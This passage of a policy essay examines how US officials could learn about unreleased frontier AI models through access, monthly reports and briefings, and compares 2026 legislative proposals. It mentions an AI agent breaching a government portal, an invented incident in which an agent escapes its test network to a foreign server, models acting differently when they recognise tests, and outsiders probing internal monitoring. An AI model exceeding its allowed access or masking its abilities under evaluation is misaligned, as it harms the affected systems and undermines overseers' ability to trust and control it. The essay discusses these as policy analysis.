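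The Medicare breach suggests how such a channel could fail. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese government portal instead, and the company had informed Washington as slowly as it informed Australia, American officials would have had nothing to report over the hotline for almost three months. In that time, Chinese investigators might have found the intrusion and traced it to American servers. They would then have had to decide whether Washington's silence meant ignorance or guilt. A working hotline could make the silence look worse, because each government has promised to warn the other.

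Officials could reduce this risk by saying openly what the channel covers. They might promise to report serious incidents within a day of learning about them, which they can control, and avoid promising that none has happened. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. In such a case, even a delay in an agency telling the president would be dangerous.

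### Whether any signal has gone wrong for this reason

No public record from 2026 shows a leader's threat, promise or assessment going wrong because the leader didn't know about an unreleased model in their own country.

Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic is the closest example of an outdated picture distorting a deterrent signal. If one of its aims was to show China that Washington would keep the best American models out of reach, it may not have covered the successor that Anthropic was reportedly finishing. But nobody has confirmed that model's date or what Lutnick knew, and he may have left it out because no foreign customer could use it yet.

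Senator Warner's disputed claim about Mythos and classified systems was specific, but it came from a senator and apparently resulted from a loose retelling of test results, not from an old model. No reaction from Beijing is on record.

Some contradictory signals have simpler explanations than an outdated picture of AI models. On September 29, four days after Xi's visit ended with an agreement on an AI dialogue, Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. In Shenzhen he again opposed global rules while Xi called for coordination on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. The president's stated views would be enough to explain any uncertainty among Chinese officials about what the United States wanted.

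The absence of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists. To prove one, a historian would need the laboratory's records, the president's briefing papers and the rival's interpretation of the president's statements, all of which companies and governments keep secret. The Japanese and Russian estimates from 1904 became useful to scholars only when archives and memoirs became available, long after the war.

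## Proposals for confidential access, reports and briefings

In 2026, think tanks, members of Congress and the AI companies themselves proposed ways to tell the US government more about frontier models. Some would let officials test a model, and others would have its developer send them a report. None had become law by December 1. Most of the proposals' backers wanted to prevent accidents and misuse, not to improve deterrence, so the information would usually go to an agency, with no set procedure for passing it to the president.

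### The event that starts the duty

A duty that started at release would never have applied to Anthropic's Model 2, which the company did not plan to release. A duty that started with internal use would have applied to Model 2 by mid-July and to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before its launch. The end of training usually comes even earlier, but is hard to define because companies keep training models that their staff already use.

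The America First Policy Institute's proposals, published in July, would cover a model as soon as it matched or beat the company's best other model on the classified cyber benchmark that agencies developed under Executive Order 14409. The model's stage of development and the company's plans for release would make no difference.

This trigger has practical problems. Models improve throughout training, so in the last weeks each saved copy might beat the one before and set off another notice. Requiring a minimum improvement would fix that. The company would also have to run a classified test on unfinished models. Outsiders can't judge how well the test works because, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes, the White House has not disclosed what is in it. The institute would add similar benchmarks for other dangers, such as biological weapons, as models become more capable. Until agencies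 had a benchmark for AI research, the trigger would share the order's narrow focus on cyber.

Another approach is to put the duty on the developer. *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends this because a system's abilities depend on the surrounding software and available computing power as well as on the model. The duty would also continue when a company renamed or retrained a model.

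Congress would then have to decide which developers to cover. Americans for Responsible Innovation's later blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), covers any developer that has started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent $100 million on training in the past year. Safe Superintelligence, which is probably exempt under the state laws' revenue tests, would be covered as soon as it began a large enough run. The blueprint's definition of deployment also includes internal use, which lawyers still argue about under the EU's AI Act.

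### Access to the model

The America First Policy Institute's simplest option requires no new law. The agencies that run the testing framework would announce that the order's clause on models "under development" means immediate access to any model that meets the institute's trigger. Companies could still refuse because the framework is voluntary, but they would know what officials were asking for.

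The institute's stronger option is for the president to make access compulsory. Top companies would have to submit each new covered model to agencies such as the NSA and the Treasury. They would also have to submit any model that would probably pass the threshold if tested, so that a company could not avoid the duty by not testing. The institute does not name the law the president would rely on. Biden used the Defense Production Act to demand information. Forcing a company to hand over a working model would go further, so a company might well challenge the order in court.

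The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would make access compulsory. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them, and again before deploying substantially changed versions. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to check whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

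Public accounts of the bill don't specify whether "deployment" includes use by a company's own staff. It seems more likely to mean release. Gottheimer has talked about examining models before they reach users, and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes reviews before a company releases a new version. If so, the NSA would have no right to see Model 2. If internal use did count, a company's researchers might have to wait up to 60 days before working with their own model, a far heavier burden than the sponsors have described.

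An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, would assign the testing to the Energy Department, which already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. According to the text on Congress.wiki, nobody could deploy an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. A company could argue that a model used only by its own staff is not in commerce.

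### The case against handing models over

Every agency that holds a copy of a model is another place it could be stolen from. The America First Policy Institute argues that the risk of theft is also a reason to give the government access, because a rival that stole an unreleased model the US government had never seen would have a better hacking tool than the people defending American networks. Both arguments can be right, because access may make theft more likely but less harmful. Suppose access raised the chance of a theft from 10% to 12% but cut the expected damage from a theft by a third, because defenders had already fixed the worst weaknesses. Expected losses would then fall by a fifth. Nobody knows the real figures, and defenders would gain much less if the NSA did not share its findings with them.

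Officials can avoid most of the extra risk by testing the model on the developer's own servers, so that the weights never leave, but the company could then see what the NSA was testing for. Agencies could use company servers for ordinary tests and a secure government site for the few that draw on secrets. Another bill would have the NSA write a guide to protecting model weights and countering spies, according to PYMNTS. The NSA would have to report on the guide to the congressional intelligence committees within 180 days and again a year later.

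A government could also misuse a powerful model. The NSA spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and the version it tests might have no safeguards. Anthropic would have particular reason to worry, because it fell out with the Pentagon over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Written limits on use, access logs and a separate testing staff would help. Leaving the tests to CAISI, which does no spying, would help more. But the institute that proposed the compulsory option wants agencies such as the NSA to have the best cyber tools before anyone else does. Operational use would be part of that option's purpose, so a safeguard against misuse would have to specify which operations were acceptable.

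Companies also object to delay. OpenAI has recently released top models about two and a half months apart, and a 60-day review would take up most of that time. If staff kept using the model during the review, the gap between unreleased and released models would also grow, leaving the public and allied governments further behind while the NSA caught up.

The American AI Security Act limits the delay by letting a developer proceed when the government is late. Starting the review earlier would help more, because much of the delay comes from tying its start to a planned release. Companies already spend weeks on safety work between the end of training and release, and a review that began when training ended could run at the same time.

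### Reports in place of access

The America First Policy Institute's remaining option is for companies to report regularly, for example every month, to the NSA, the Treasury, CAISI and other offices. The reports would give benchmark scores, the computing power devoted to unreleased models, and weaknesses in the models and the systems that run them. The president could require or request the reports, and he wouldn't need a copy of a model to know what he could truthfully say about it. The institute accepts that officials would give up some chance to strengthen their defenses in return for a better overall picture.

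The August blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would have AI developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own research, and another report within four business days of discovering a material change. The group borrowed this schedule from financial regulation, which requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to file quarterly accounts and disclose major events within days. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework the group proposed in October that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

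The quarterly filings would specify what Anthropic left vague with the word "heavily" in its account of Model 2. Companies would have to report figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of the output that a person examines. They could add their own estimates, such as the hours of human research that AI replaced, but only as a supplement. The filings cover only AI research, so officials would learn about hacking skills through government examinations of the developer, which the blueprint also proposes.

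Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on their internal models every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. A developer would explain how these models' abilities differ from those of its public models, how long they work without human direction, and what share of the computing power it uses to run models goes to them, averaged over a month. Regulators and trusted outside testers would get the details, and the public would get a summary.

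The list suits a safety regulator better than a national security adviser. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of internal deployments, how long each had been running and the time horizons of their tasks, but gave these a lower priority. An adviser comparing two countries would probably rank them near the top, since they help show how much work a laboratory gets out of a model.

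The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would let CAISI request similar figures from developers that take part in its tests, including estimates of work that no human reviewed. Whitesides said that Washington was "essentially flying blind" on how fast companies were handing research over to AI. But taking part would stay voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, so a developer could withhold its figures by declining the tests.

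### The FRONTIER Act and the companies' own plans

The main House bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (H.R. 9925), relies on private assessors. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is a cosponsor.

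According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, the bill would require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, and auditors would check every year that they were following them. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire assessors, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether those plans were good enough, including for models used inside the company. These thresholds would exclude Safe Superintelligence from the assessor requirement.

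The newsletter warns that a handful of licensed assessors would become a bottleneck and keep new companies out. A bigger weakness for deterrence is that assessors judge whether a company controls its risks. They might see the country's best model months before its release and report only that the company's safety plan was adequate. Roll Call reported that an earlier draft sent the audit results to CAISI, but those results also concerned compliance and risk management.

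Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Officials would get some of the information that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants in the quarterly filings it proposes.

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on June 2 (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). By September, according to the newsletter, its lobbyists were backing regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act, so the bill is a fair guide to what OpenAI would accept.

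Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill under which outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each large developer and its models. The evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report any "imminent enumerated risk". According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, this means a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers would also report major safety incidents to Commerce.

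Officials would learn little from these reports about a model that was very strong but seemed safe. Model 2 would probably not have qualified. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If it overrode California's requirement for internal-use summaries, American governments would know less about internal models than they do now. The draft does have a broader scope than the FRONTIER Act's strictest tier. The published framework it follows applies to developers that build very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research, so it could cover a rich laboratory with no product.

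Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, the government could stop a model only if Commerce persuaded a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a company's internal use. That would restrict officials in an emergency, but it could also make companies more open, because a developer that remembers the 90 minutes Anthropic got in June would tell officials more about its models if they couldn't shut one down by letter.

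### What monthly reports would save

If companies report monthly, officials' information about their models is half a month old on average and at most a month old, plus the time it takes to write and deliver the report. If officials learn of models only at release, their information is about two months old for a model the company plans to sell and six months old for one it deliberately holds back.

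The table applies the earlier formula, 2^(L/D), with the best time horizon doubling every four months. The last column adds a month for news to travel from the company to the leader. Four business days are about a fifth of a month.

| When the company tells officials | Average age of the picture | Horizon understated | Understated after one more month |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release, model held back | 6 months | 2.8 times | 3.4 times |
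| At release, model for sale | 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Every quarter | 1.5 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Every month | 0.5 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Four business days after a change | 0.2 months | About 1.0 times | 1.2 times |

Quarterly reports are hardly better than notice at release for a model that will soon be on sale. Monthly reports cut the error in the horizon from a factor of 1.4 to 1.1, but a month's delay inside the government undoes most of that improvement. If the doubling time fell to two months, notice at release would understate the horizon by a factor of 2, and monthly reports by a factor of only 1.2.

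Monthly reports would help most with models that never go on sale, because officials might otherwise never hear of them. A report on August 1 would have covered Model 2 two weeks before Anthropic's public account of it. A report on March 1 would have covered Mythos Preview within a week of its first use, up to five weeks before officials heard of it. Monthly reports would not have revealed the Medicare breach before mid-August, because OpenAI hadn't noticed it until then.

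A company that finished a model the day after a report could still wait almost a month to disclose it. The four-day notice in the Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint would close that gap, provided the law defines a "material" change in numbers. Charnock and colleagues admit that someone still has to work out such a definition.

### Weak points in a report

The company supplies the numbers in its reports, and Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider can hardly check them without access to internal models. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can embarrass them later. That may be too optimistic for claims about a model's capabilities, which a company has reason to exaggerate if it wants a defense contract and to understate if it fears export controls.

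Honest figures can also mislead officials. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff estimated an average fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. In August, however, the company believed that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. An official who saw only the staff's estimate could badly overestimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

CAISI could repeat a sample of the tests, and auditors could compare a company's stated use of computing power with its server records. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes penalizing knowingly false statements while protecting developers that correct honest mistakes. No company would be penalized just for making a truthful disclosure.

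A model that recognizes a test may also act more cautiously than it would in ordinary work, or perform worse. Its scores would then misrepresent its abilities, even if they were reported accurately. More tests of the same kind won't solve this. Records of the model's months of real work inside the company are better evidence, and a report on internal use, unlike a short government test, can draw on them.

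The main objection to putting this information on paper is that it could leak. Competitors could learn of a new model long before its release, and Charnock and colleagues worry that news of a big shift of computing power to internal research would push other companies to do the same. Foreign spies would also want the reports. The most dangerous part of the institute's monthly report is the list of weaknesses in models and infrastructure, which a thief could use to break in. Engineers need that list to fix the weaknesses, but the president doesn't, so companies should send it separately and to fewer people. A leak of the rest would do less harm, and might even make a rival easier to deter if it revealed a real American strength.

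The agencies may not be able to handle the work. Five companies have agreements with CAISI, so monthly reports would come to 60 a year. The center completed about two evaluations a month on a budget of $10 million. Reading a short report takes far less work than testing a model, particularly if the company can mostly confirm what it wrote last time, but most of the work is in checking the reports. A draft bill in June would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks the government can maintain enough expertise but probably can't examine every developer continuously, and would eventually share the work with accredited private firms.

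### A sample briefing

The entries below describe an invented laboratory in an invented month. Officials would compile real entries from the company's report, CAISI's checks and intelligence on foreign models.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changed | Staff began using a new model on March 9. The company has no plan to release it. |
| Best scores against the last release | Completed 62% of the classified cyber tasks with safeguards off; the company's best released model completed 41%. Four points ahead on a general index, or about three months of progress. |
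| Scale of internal use | Takes 30% of the computing power the company uses to run models. About 20,000 agents work at a time, mostly on AI research. People check one in eight of their changes. |
| Incidents | On March 17 an agent left its test network and reached a university server in Canada. The company told the Canadian government the next day. No sign of access to Chinese or Russian systems. |
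| Foreign comparison | No known Chinese model matches the cyber score. Little information on unreleased Chinese models. |
| Confidence | High on the dates. Moderate on the cyber score, because CAISI repeated only half the tasks. Low on how much the model speeds up research, which is the company's own estimate. |
| Effect on public statements | Do not promise that American models cannot break into industrial control systems unaided. Do not call the cyber lead lasting. |

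The president's advisers would read the whole page, but he might hear only that one company has a model that breaks into networks much better than anything on sale, that China probably has nothing like it, and that he should avoid making one particular promise. None of the proposals includes the last row of the table. A company couldn't write that row because it doesn't know what the president plans to say. The writer would have to be someone who has seen both the test results and the drafts of his speeches.

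Two of the rows need several months of data to be useful. An adviser can't tell whether 20,000 agents is a lot without the previous figures, and the incident row means little if the company has only just started looking for incidents. Companies should therefore report in the same format each time, even in months when nothing has happened.

### Who would brief the leader

The simplest way to get such a page to the president is to add it to the President's Daily Brief, which Jay Clayton oversees as Director of National Intelligence. He could set up a monthly page on American models without a new office, and it could continue after the Super Intelligence Force's mandate runs out. Companies would still have to agree to supply the information. Because intelligence officers would be writing about American firms, lawyers would need to confirm that they used only information the firms had volunteered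 or were legally required to provide.

Each laboratory would need a few people to answer the government's questions. They could describe their own company's model without security clearances, so briefings could begin before vetting was finished. They would need clearances to hear what the government knows in return.

Outside evaluators working inside a company could learn of a model almost as soon as the company's own staff. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give a team of such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic plans to offer them desks, badges and laptops, and Sam Altman quickly committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators too, New Jersey 101.5 reports. Outsiders have already had shorter visits. According to Charnock and colleagues, a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring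 and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk report.

These evaluators work for private organizations and monitor safety, so they have no obligation to tell the president about a stronger model. A company could let them send a named official one sentence whenever staff started using a new best model. This would be quick and take little effort, but it would also make the evaluators partly government informants. Engineers might then stop talking to them freely, which would damage their safety work. It would be better for the company to send the notice itself and for the evaluators only to confirm, when officials ask, that it was accurate.

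Congress could also receive briefings. Gottheimer wants briefings for lawmakers to continue, and the intelligence committees already have secure rooms and cleared staff. The law requires the president to keep those committees informed of intelligence activities, but a private company's model is not an intelligence activity, so they have no standing right to hear about it. Briefing a few committee leaders would make it harder for a White House to suppress an unwelcome finding. It would also increase the number of people who might repeat the findings imprecisely, as the dispute over Senator Warner's account of Mythos showed.

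### Whether a leader would exploit the lead

Telling a leader that his country is ahead could tempt him to use the advantage. The temptation is strongest when the lead will be brief. Suppose an unreleased model has found ten unknown flaws in a rival's military networks, and the company will release the model in two months. The rival will then be able to find and fix the same flaws, so a president who wants to use them has to act before the release. If he had learned of the model only when it was released, he would not have had that option.

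The early history of the atomic bomb is somewhat reassuring. The United States was the only country with the bomb from July 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, and Truman did not use it against the Soviet Union. But this precedent is less reassuring for cyber weapons, which are cheaper and less visible. An atomic attack would have started a war in full view of the world, whereas a president can order a cyber operation in secret and expect to deny it.

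A briefing can also restrain a leader who overrates his country's position. In the summer of 2026, Trump was already saying that the United States led China "by a lot". An estimate that the lead is only a few months, with a warning that Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models, would give him less reason to take risks than the large lead he claims in public. Withholding the estimate would not reliably prevent him from taking those risks, because an adviser who favored an attack could hear of a new model from a chief executive and tell the president about it without the caveats.

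The briefing should therefore cover how long a lead is likely to last, how sure officials are, and how the rival might respond if it noticed an attack. Even a fully informed leader might choose badly, and it might be safer for everyone if a leader inclined to gamble didn't know about a brief advantage.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of the proposals had a clear path through Congress. The American AI Security Act was before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. By December 1, he had not agreed to Trahan's rewrite, and she was considering advancing it without him, so a vote that month looked unlikely. Anthropic's bill was still a private draft when Baker Botts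 described it in November.

Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that senators were holding separate talks in September on whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test their products. The secretary sits in the cabinet, so a worrying result could reach the president quickly, but the proposal was about preventing harm, not reporting capabilities.

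| Proposal | Trigger | Recipient | Frequency | Legal force | Route to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| America First Policy Institute, wider access | Model matches or beats the company's best | NSA, Treasury, CISA and others | Each such model | Voluntary | None set |
| America First Policy Institute, required access | As above, for models that pass the cyber threshold or probably would | NSA, Treasury and others | Each such model | Presidential requirement | None set |
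| America First Policy Institute, reports | Calendar | NSA, Treasury, CAISI and others | For example, monthly | Voluntary or required | None set |
| American AI Security Act | Release, or deployment after substantial changes; internal use unclear | NSA | Each model; up to 60 days | Required, if enacted | None in public accounts |
| FRONTIER Act, before the rewrite | Size of developer; incidents | Commerce and licensed assessors | Yearly audits; continuing assessment of the largest | Required, if enacted | None in public accounts |
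| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Calendar, or a material change | Federal regulator | Quarterly, or within four business days | Required, if enacted | Yearly public summary only |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators find an imminent risk; incidents | Commerce | Within 72 hours of an assessment | Required, if enacted | Possibly through the Commerce Secretary |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Taking part in CAISI's tests | CAISI | On request | Voluntary | None in public accounts |
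| Charnock and colleagues | Significant change, or calendar | Regulators and trusted testers | At least every 90 days | Depends on who adopts it | None set |

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lau and colleagues put the new majorities at no fewer than 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so with 56 seats the Democrats would need the votes of at least four Republicans.

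Supporters would need many more votes to override a veto. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI, because existing powers were enough. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

Congressional committee chairs could subpoena companies, without the president's approval, to list their unreleased models in a closed session. Democrats have already signaled that they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The companies might resist, and members would still have to decide whether to share the answers with a president from the other party. If they didn't, Congress could know more about American models than the president does.

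The president could act before Congress passes a bill or the Super Intelligence Force finishes its work in February. He could have agencies adopt the institute's broader reading of the testing order and ask the leading companies for a voluntary monthly report. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all given officials access to models before release, but a company's answer about a model it never meant to release would be a better test of how far such cooperation goes.
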